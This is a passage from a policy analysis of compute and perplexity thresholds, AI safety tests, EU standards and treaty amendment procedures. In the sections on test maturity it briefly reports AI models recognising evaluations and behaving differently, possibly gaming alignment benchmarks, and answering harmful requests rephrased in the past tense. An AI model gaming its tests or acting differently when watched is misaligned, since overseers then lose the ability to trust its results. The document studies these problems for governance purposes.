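Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure on 30 November. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would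 check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Published scores show how wrong a date or limit based on past trends could be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. A limit set 0.11 below the current score would be five years away at the old rate but less than nine months away at the new one.

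Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but described three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less able model first.

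Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These comparisons are not exact, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not test every model under the same settings. But OpenAI's own pretraining scores also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress in reasoning that followed.

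Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a badly chosen measure would both miss dangerous models and steer developers towards a riskier way of building them.

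A limit based on perplexity per token has to account for how each company splits text into tokens. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Davidmanheim warned that a simple comparison would therefore place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees answered that nobody had proposed a simple comparison and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment probably is easy, but a treaty would have to specify it, and somebody would have to revise it when a company changed how it splits text.

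Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These objections came twelve days after Pachocki's proposal. Unlike members of a treaty, companies discussing a voluntary limit can change their minds that fast.

### How a list of risks narrows the search

Compute and perplexity are rough measures of how powerful a model is. Rule-writers also have to specify which kinds of harm developers should look for, and they usually do this with a list. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted systems mainly by their use, with hiring, credit scoring and policing among the high-risk uses. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models,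 which was fairly easy because the act was still a draft.

The EU's later code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are sensible choices, but once a rule lists specific risks, companies hire specialists in them, outside laboratories build tests for them and regulators ask for the results. Evidence therefore builds up mainly on the listed risks. Anyone who later wants to add another will have little evidence to support the change, partly because nobody had a reason to collect evidence on a risk that wasn't listed.

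A missing category can be harder to correct than an outdated number. McCandlish could show that a compute threshold was too high by publishing a few figures, but a danger that no one has tested for has no test results to publish, and it may go unnoticed until it does harm. The Royal Commission could not have learned about carbon dioxide from its work on dust from motor cars. Pachocki similarly concedes, about the abilities he expects from the next models, that "we may not be testing for them today".

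A broad category avoids this problem but can be too vague. Ansari reports the researcher Carey's objection that the AI Act's term "systemic risk" is so uncertain that private companies end up making important decisions about what counts as a risk. The EU's code combines the two approaches by requiring developers to look for other systemic risks as well as the four it lists. This is better than a closed list, but a company has little reason to search hard for a new danger that could delay its product.

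### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. They see a threshold as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and don't think it should measure danger. Ansari, who criticises thresholds at length, still considers them useful and even necessary for this purpose. A compute threshold spares the many developers who train only small models from scrutiny. It also applies regardless of what harm a model might cause, so it can bring a model to regulators' attention even when no list of risks includes the danger it poses.

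When a threshold is used as a filter, covering too many models does limited harm. Some ordinary models get evaluations they didn't need, and under the AI Act their developers can argue that they pose no systemic risk. Missing dangerous models is a bigger problem, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine models below the threshold. The act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, but the Commission must first suspect a problem. McCandlish suggests lowering the threshold for large developers and also considering what their models can do, which would make finding dangerous models depend less on the Commission's suspicions.

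The defence does not extend to the bans in the draft treaties. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, no later evaluation could clear a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the run itself would be the violation. The parties would have to set the limit correctly, or at least too low rather than too high, and keep correcting it for as long as the agreement lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

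## How today's safety tests can harden into compliance requirements

A model that crosses a compute threshold usually undergoes a safety evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do and helps developers and regulators judge its risk. Rules can lock in these tests just as they can lock in compute thresholds. A treaty that didn't mention compute could still commit governments to a poor measurement if it required models to pass a test that researchers had since stopped trusting.

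No international agreement yet requires a particular AI safety test. But such a requirement could come about through the ordinary steps of product regulation, and one European AI standard has already gone through most of them.

### From research test to legal presumption

Suppose a university group writes 300 questions to find out whether an AI model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The group wants to learn about current models and expects to replace the questions in a year or two. Developers then start reporting their scores, because using a published test takes less work than writing one and lets them compare each model with the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that companies and governments already rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model.

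By this stage, people have reasons to keep the test that have little to do with its quality. Its developers have grants and contracts that depend on it, and companies that scored well have told their customers so.

Next, a standards body writes the test into a published standard. For the EU's AI Act, CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, do this through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Companies that send staff to such a committee have an obvious reason to propose the methods they already use. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had earlier questioned the European Commission about the two associations' transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

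The standard then gains legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Companies may use another method, but they must then persuade the authorities that it is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

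One AI standard has reached this point. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. EVS, the Estonian standards body, calls it one of the first building blocks, with further standards to cover areas such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. EN 18286 should become outdated fairly slowly because it covers how a company manages quality and contains no test of a model's dangerous abilities. A standard built around the 300 virus questions would go through the same procedure but become outdated much faster.

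A presumption of conformity can also give auditors, companies and officials reasons to keep a test even if they don't think it is any good. Auditors train staff and buy software for it. A company that has passed holds a certificate that newer rivals still have to pay for, and it might lose that certificate under a better test. Officials gain a result they can defend in court.

Companies may also promise less once their commitments are legally enforceable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic supplemented its voluntary safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because a company that expects its methods to change has good reason to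 keep them out of a binding text, which may then require less than the company already does.

### Citing a standard in an international agreement

Negotiators who want a treaty to require a test can cite an existing standard instead of designing one. Governments whose laboratories run the test and whose companies pass it will want them to do so. Much then depends on whether the treaty cites the standard as it stood on a particular date or with later updates.

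The World Trade Organization's founding agreements of 1994 contain both fixed and updatable references to outside rules. The agreement on intellectual property requires members to follow the 1967 text of an older convention on patents and trademarks. The agreement on food safety refers to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, without naming an edition, so Codex can revise them without members amending the agreement.

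If an AI treaty cited the 2027 edition of the virus test, a developer in 2032 would still have to pass the 2027 questions, and improving them would mean amending the treaty. Citing whichever edition is current would avoid this rule lock-in, but every revision by the standards committee would then change what governments had agreed to. A country with no expert on the committee might be bound by a test it had no part in choosing. Legislatures understandably dislike this, and a government that distrusts the committee will press for the treaty to name a specific edition. Citing the current edition also helps only if the committee revises the test, and its members may include the auditors and companies that would rather keep it unchanged.

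A standard can spread between countries even without an AI treaty. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country writing a mandatory rule for products must use the relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is about to be completed. It may depart from the standard only where the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of fundamental technological problems. Countries also have an incentive to follow the standard, because under Article 2.5 the WTO presumes that a rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows the standard and serves certain aims, such as safety.

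A country cannot assume that an old rule is safe from a WTO challenge when an international standard differs from it. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, while the Codex standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifying word. Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the regulation, even though it was older than the trade agreement.

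For AI, this means that a regulator who copies an international test is in a safer legal position than one who writes a better test. But the pressure has limits. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body required the complaining country to prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate, which would be hard to prove about a test that every new model passes. The Appellate Body also stopped taking new cases in 2019, so enforcement is weaker than it was. Finally, the agreement covers goods. It clearly applies to AI built into a machine or a medical device, but a model used over the internet may count as a service, to which Article 2.4 does not apply.

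### How mature the tests are

Turning today's safety tests into compliance requirements is a bigger problem because the tests are not yet good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards.

According to the report, many tests fail to measure the ability they are supposed to. For example, models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions and score higher than their real ability warrants. Even a valid score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. In one study the report describes, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories, yet they scored about the same as more reliable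 models on standard benchmarks. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users will try. Some models refused a harmful request but answered it when the user rephrased it in the past tense.

A test can also become less informative over time. A benchmark is saturated when so many models score near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes more capable models from less capable ones. A regulation that uses the benchmark to rule out a dangerous ability can then no longer do so. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

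*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's assessment, explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The assessment itself, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also records that Anthropic had updated two thresholds in its safety policy since its previous risk report in February, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can make such changes in six months, but a treaty that had copied the February thresholds would still contain the old ones.

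METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

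The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, which a developer could read as a pass. But their main reason for agreeing weakens as models become more capable, and a later assessment would need the methods they doubted. If a treaty had made those methods the test of compliance in 2026, a much more dangerous model might pass it in 2028. The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

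METR's other reviews in 2026 found similar problems with the evidence on automated research. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even experts with unusual access to the company's data could not settle whether its models had crossed its own threshold, and inspectors from a rival state would find this harder.

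The difficulty seems to be growing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

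### Late standards and the "state of the art"

Europe has already had to write standards for a field in this condition. The Commission asked for standards under the AI Act in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but most were not ready. In *What happened*, adamleonsmith blames an already tight timetable, the search for consensus on one of the largest European standards committees in memory, and, more basically, the regulator's request for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out lawmakers' reasons for amending the act in 2026, lists the late standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

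Some of this delay may have done good, if it stopped the committee from publishing methods that did not work. But a missed deadline also creates pressure to publish something. In October 2025 the two associations agreed to speed up (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Under a change they described as exceptional and temporary, they now skip the formal vote if national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, and JTC 21 deals with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. A first edition can therefore gain a presumption of conformity before JTC 21 has dealt with known objections to it. By the time the second edition appears, companies and auditors will have organised their work around the first.

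Even the faster procedure is slow compared with AI progress. The enquiry on EN 18286 was due to open within weeks of that October announcement, and the standard took effect about a year later. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can handle become roughly three to eight times longer in a year. That change matters little for a standard on quality management, but it would matter a lot for a test of what agents can do.

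The EU has so far avoided naming specific tests for the most advanced general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance also asks for state-of-the-art evaluations, by which it means the forefront of research, beyond accepted practice. A developer who kept using a saturated benchmark would therefore fall short of the code, even if the code had not been amended.

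This is a sensible way to write a rule about an immature science, but someone still has to decide what the state of the art is. The companies have the most information and an interest in saying that it is what they already do. The EU's AI Office can disagree, but it would have to argue with people who know their models better. Where no good method exists, as Cotra says of loss of control, even a company that honestly uses the best one available may learn little.

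The act also calls for protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, but the state of the art moves on while a protocol is being standardised. According to the recitals, codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. A harmonised standard for these models would give that presumption, so companies that want certainty have a reason to ask for one, even if it fixes methods that the code leaves open.

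### Would compulsory testing improve the tests?

Supporters of early rules can reply that tests improve because people are required to run them. Without a legal duty, testing depends on companies' goodwill and on whatever money researchers can find. On this view, regulators who wait for mature tests before requiring them could wait a very long time.

Much of the current testing is voluntary. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body, and describes a voluntary framework that President Trump established in June 2026 for testing advanced models. It argues that standardised evaluations would lower costs for companies operating in several countries, whether or not the tests were compulsory.

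Anthropic voluntarily gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Other researchers therefore cannot check how METR reached its conclusions or build on much of what it learned. A law requiring companies to give evaluators access and publish more of the results would probably do more for the science than another voluntary agreement.

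The history of car emissions supports the reply only in part. Governments made laboratory tests compulsory from around 1970, and engineers became very good at measuring exhaust gases. But manufacturers knew the test in advance. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official test and fully controlled emissions only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The compulsory test had helped create the skills and instruments they used, but regulators had learned very little about those cars from the fact that they passed it. The EU started to require road tests in 2017.

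The case for compulsory testing is much stronger than the case for writing a particular test, with a pass mark, into a treaty. When companies must test their systems and publish the results, researchers get data and a reason to look for better methods. A fixed pass mark encourages companies to work on passing, and those that have passed then have a reason to oppose a harder test. Regulators need some power to choose tests, since companies may otherwise pick easy ones, but national agencies can hold that power without a treaty.

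Cotra thinks the world will probably need shared technical standards for loss-of-control risk, enforced across the industry and internationally. But she thinks people who talk of auditing companies now are putting "the cart before the horse", because the companies' claims are still too vague to verify. She would start with outside investigations that publish as much of their evidence as possible. As a METR employee, she has an interest in such investigations, but METR would also have plenty of work under a treaty that required audits, which she argues against rushing into.

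## How treaties are revised, and why it is harder than changing domestic law

If governments wrote a compute threshold or a safety test into a treaty and later found that it was wrong, they would have to amend the treaty. If the treaty had no amendment procedure of its own, they would follow the default rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is separate from the 1985 Vienna convention on ozone.

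### An amendment from proposal to entry into force

Suppose 46 countries have joined an AI treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms improve, and one country proposes lowering the limit to 10²⁴. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, all the others must receive notice of the proposal. Each has a right to help decide what to do about it and to help negotiate the new text.

The countries then have to adopt a text. Under Article 39, they largely follow the same rules as for making a treaty. Everyone taking part has to agree, unless they meet at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting is enough. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind anybody. Each government still has to consent, usually by ratifying the amendment, and many need their parliament's approval first. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must support ratification.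 Unless the negotiating countries agree otherwise, the amendment takes effect only when all of them have consented.

They can choose an easier condition, such as 30 ratifications. If 40 of the 46 countries then ratify, the lower limit takes effect for those 40, and the other six stay under the old one. International law treats an amendment as a new agreement, which binds only the countries that accept it. A member that rejects the amendment or never ratifies it therefore keeps its original duties.

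Two limits are now in force. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP between two countries that ratified the amendment, but still 10²⁵ between one that ratified and one that did not, because Article 30 applies whichever text both have accepted. A developer in one of the six countries can do a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without its government breaking any promise. A country that joins later is normally bound by the amended treaty, but the old text still governs its dealings with the six.

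Under Article 41, a few members can also change the treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't forbid it and the change doesn't affect the other members' rights and duties or defeat the treaty's purpose. This helps much more when a limit is too lax than when it is too strict, because members can adopt a stricter limit without taking anything away from the rest, but relaxing a ban among themselves would usually break their promise to everyone else.

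Governments sometimes change what a treaty means without amending it. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of what its members have later agreed about its meaning and how they have applied it. Boockmann and Thurner, in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, call the line between such reinterpretation and formal amendment thin. But reinterpretation depends on loose wording such as "adequate testing", which governments could come to read quite differently over ten years. They could hardly do the same with a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

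### How unanimity affects the odds

Many treaties require every member to accept an amendment before it takes effect for anyone. The Council of Europe's AI convention has this rule. If each of *n* members agrees with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 0.98:

46 members: 0.98⁴⁶ ≈ 0.39

190 members: 0.98¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.02

If every member must agree, an amendment that each government would almost certainly support has a 39% chance of passing in a group the size of the Council of Europe and a 2% chance in a treaty that covers nearly the whole world. For a 50% chance among 190 members, each would have to be 99.6% likely to agree. If two-thirds were enough, the amendment would almost certainly pass among 190 members even if each was only 80% likely to agree.

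The true odds are better than these because governments do not decide independently. Allies follow one another, and countries that want a change can offer a reluctant member something in return. But such offers also give every member a reason to hold out for one. The formula also leaves out time. When all members have to ratify, the amendment takes effect only after the last parliament has voted.

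### What 691 environmental treaties show

The best evidence on how countries provide for treaty revision comes from a survey of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, each with at least three member states. These treaties are a reasonable comparison for AI because negotiators know that the science will change. The researchers read every treaty for references to changing the main text or an annex, then checked whether it set out a procedure for doing so.

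Of the 691 treaties in the survey, 335 (48.5%) contain a revision procedure, and the other 356 rely on the default rules. Only one of the treaties from before 1945 has such a procedure, a 1911 agreement on fur seals in the North Pacific, but by the early 2000s almost 70% of new treaties had one. Many treaties have more than one, for instance a strict procedure for the main text and an easier one for an annex, so the survey covers 491 procedures.

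Treaties without an amendment procedure had been amended 0.10 times on average, compared with 1.42 times for those with one. The procedure itself probably explains only part of this fourteenfold difference. Governments are more likely to include a procedure when they expect to need it. Treaties without one also tend to be smaller, with a median of six members against 13, and six countries can easily replace an old treaty with a new one.

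The researchers sorted the procedures into four groups by whether one country can block an amendment and whether it can stay out of one that the others have passed.

| Family | How an amendment works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Nothing changes until every member has consented | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Any member can block adoption; afterwards, members can stay under the old text | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
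| Soft Majority | A majority can adopt it; members can stay under the old text | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | A majority can adopt it, and members must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

In the two veto families, which make up 54% of the procedures, one country can block an amendment for everyone. Vetoes are most common in small treaties, where unanimity is easier to reach. Large treaties more often have Soft Majority procedures, and countries amend those treaties most.

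Even a Soft Majority procedure can be very slow. In December 2012 the members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, adopted an amendment that set new emission targets for 2013 to 2020. Three-quarters of them had to accept the amendment before it could take effect. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Hard Majority procedures are weaker than they look. There are only 30 of them, and 14 make a country that refuses an amendment leave the treaty. The other 16 can bind a country to a change it rejected, but they mostly concern minor matters or have other safeguards. Under the 1963 treaty that partly banned nuclear tests, for example, a majority can bind other members, but the United States, Britain and Russia each have a veto. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in which a small council could change the compute thresholds, would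 give its leading members similar power. The survey also names a few treaties that let a majority impose important changes on everyone, but it found that their members had never amended any of them.

The researchers expected amendment procedures to have become easier over time, but found no such trend. About two decades earlier, Boockmann and Thurner had studied 400 treaties, protocols and annexes and concluded that treaties had become less flexible since the 1970s. The later survey is better evidence of a trend because it covers far more treaties, and because Boockmann and Thurner selected treaties that experts considered important.

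Treaties that include the United States or Russia were more likely than others to have a Hard Veto. This is only a correlation, but a plausible reason is that a powerful country gives up more when it lets others outvote it. An AI treaty would need both the United States and China. China's treaties more often have Soft Majority procedures, but the researchers think this is partly because China mainly joins large agreements.

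### Tacit acceptance

Shipping has a much better record of revision. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers matters such as lifeboats, fire protection and navigation equipment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, keeps it up to date. Under the 1960 version, however, two-thirds of the members had to accept an amendment before it took effect. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances.

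Few governments objected strongly to these amendments, but most did not get round to accepting them. So in 1974 governments wrote a new convention that included the stalled amendments and a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a set date.

An IMO committee adopts an amendment to a technical annex by a two-thirds vote. The amendment then waits two years, which the committee can shorten to one. For most annexes, it takes effect after that unless objections have come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A member that objects in time is exempt. In a treaty with 150 members, the old rule required 100 governments to accept an amendment before it took effect. Under the new procedure, called tacit acceptance, more than 50 must object to block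 it.

Tacit acceptance is compatible with the principle that treaties bind only those who consent, because members agreed to the procedure when they joined. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Governments have amended the 1974 convention 58 times, and its associated codes and other mandatory texts 115 times, according to the survey of environmental treaties. One recent change, described in IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*, requires new container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tonnage or more to have an electronic inclinometer or another way to measure the ship's roll.

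The procedure became fast enough that governments chose to slow it down. SOLAS amendments now take effect only once every four years, except in exceptional circumstances, and *Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025) gives 1 January 2028 as the next date. A regular cycle helps shipbuilders, who have to settle a design years before the ship sails. AI developers would probably ask for a similar cycle, but a test of what AI agents can do might be badly out of date within four years.

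Tacit acceptance also begins only after governments have adopted an amendment. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft amendment to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which also allows tacit acceptance. The amendment was meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions through a fuel standard and a charge on emissions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) recounts that a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption later that year, so the period for objections did not begin.

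The delay continued when the IMO meeting that ended on 4 December 2026 did not hold the expected vote, according to Gao (2026) in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Governments will negotiate a new text, with rules that would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying the organisation would need its members' cooperation to carry out the rules. Some delegations also argue that the fast procedure does not cover such a plan because compulsory payments fall outside the relevant annex (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026).

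Tacit acceptance therefore works much better against neglect than against opposition. Governments can leave rules on inclinometers to their maritime experts, but they notice a charge on fuel because it costs particular countries a lot of money. Some AI provisions, such as the format for reporting an incident, might be more like the inclinometer rules. A lower compute threshold that stopped a leading company's next model would be much more like the fuel charge.

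### Adjustments and opt-outs

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has an even stronger procedure for changing some of its limits. Members can adopt an "adjustment", which tightens or otherwise changes the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and no member can opt out.

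Adding a new chemical still takes an ordinary amendment, which members must ratify. In June 1990 governments used both procedures at one meeting in London. An adjustment replaced the original 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect for every member in March 1991. The amendment, which added further chemicals, took effect in August 1992, but only for the countries that had ratified it.

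This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI threshold, since members corrected an important number quickly and without exceptions. But they had agreed in advance which numbers they could adjust, and in practice they have adjusted them by consensus. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so they could survive a faster phase-out. An AI treaty could make its compute threshold adjustable in the same way, but replacing compute with a different measure would probably still require an amendment.

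Countries that will not accept such a procedure can instead agree to opt-outs, which let a majority go ahead without binding the rest. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It began with 12 substances, and its members have regularly added more. An addition normally binds every member that does not object within a year, but a country can declare when it joins that additions will bind it only if it formally accepts them. At the time of the survey, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11.

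Opt-outs split a treaty faster than the number of countries staying out would suggest. A treaty among six countries creates duties between 15 pairs of them. If one country rejects an amendment, five of the 15 pairs stay under the old text, and if two reject it, nine do. In general, with *n* members of which *k* stay out, the share of pairs under the new text is:

(n − k)(n − k − 1) / n(n − 1)

In a treaty with 190 members, 20 opt-outs would leave about 80% of the pairs of members under the new text. For AI, which countries opted out would matter much more than how many. If only the United States and China rejected a stricter threshold, almost 98% of the pairs would be under the new text, but the limit would not apply to most of the largest training runs. Opt-outs are less of a problem for a duty that is useful even when only some countries accept it, such as telling other members about accidents.

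### Treaties that expire

Governments can also avoid keeping a bad rule by giving the treaty an end date. In a model by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, governments that cannot tell how much they will gain or lose from a treaty can agree to a limited term, see how it turns out, and then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are, the more useful a limited term becomes. Renegotiation is expensive, as Boockmann and Thurner report from her work, so governments do not put an end date on every treaty.

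An end date changes what happens when talks to revise a treaty fail. Under an ordinary treaty, a country that likes the existing text can block an amendment and keep that text. If the treaty is about to expire, blocking the new text means losing the old one as well, so every country that wants some rule has a reason to compromise. The danger is that a country that wants no rule at all can get its way by waiting for the treaty to expire.

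The agreement that created Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, reduced that danger. In 1964 nobody knew which kind of satellite system would work best commercially or how much traffic it would carry. The United States had most of the technology, and its company Comsat managed the system and held about 61% of the initial investment shares, which also determined votes. Other countries did not want that arrangement to become permanent, but they also did not want to delay launches until they had a fairer one.

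So they signed an interim agreement. It required Intelsat's governing committee to report by the start of 1969 on the form of a permanent arrangement, after which governments would hold a conference. The interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so no country could end the system by stalling. By the time of the conference, Intelsat's satellites covered the world, and governments had several years of traffic and cost data to use in their arguments. They agreed on a permanent text in 1971, which took effect in 1973. It capped any member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40% and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff.

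Intelsat is a good example of deliberately postponing a decision until people know more. Agreeing on the permanent text took two years longer than planned, even though every member wanted a working satellite system. Governments negotiating over AI might not have such a strong common interest. If a strict interim ban stayed in force until everyone agreed on a replacement, countries that liked the ban could stall and keep it in place past its end date for as long as they wished.

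All 400 environmental treaty texts that Boockmann and Thurner examined were unlimited in duration, and only about 11% set a date for a possible revision.

### Why countries resist easy revision

Countries keep insisting on vetoes even though faster procedures exist and some of them work. Boockmann and Thurner give an economic explanation. Complying with a treaty often means spending money that a government can't get back, and it will be reluctant to spend it if other countries can easily change the terms afterwards.

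One example is oil pollution from tankers. A 1954 convention limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea and left owners to decide how to comply, often without buying anything new. MARPOL, which governments agreed in 1973, required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, the water that keeps an empty ship stable. Once an owner has built such a tanker, the money can't be recovered. If governments later dropped the requirement, competitors could build cheaper ships, and the owner who had already complied would lose out.

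A country can lose such an investment in two ways. After it has spent the money, other members can threaten to leave or stop complying unless it makes concessions, and it has more to lose than they do. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It exists under any amendment rule, but Boockmann and Thurner think majority voting makes it worse, because a country making threats can play groups of members off against each other. The country that invested can also be outvoted without anyone making threats. A cautious government that expects either outcome will invest less in the treaty, or refuse to join unless it has a veto.

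If this explanation is right, countries should accept easier amendment procedures for annexes, which are narrower than main treaty texts and put less money at risk. Boockmann and Thurner found that they do. Only 3% of main treaty texts let an amendment take effect without ratification unless members object, compared with 17% of annexes and similar attachments and 71% of the appendices to those annexes. But the study had no direct measure of how much irreversible spending each treaty required, so these figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. Another possible reason for the pattern is that governments find it easier to leave details to experts.

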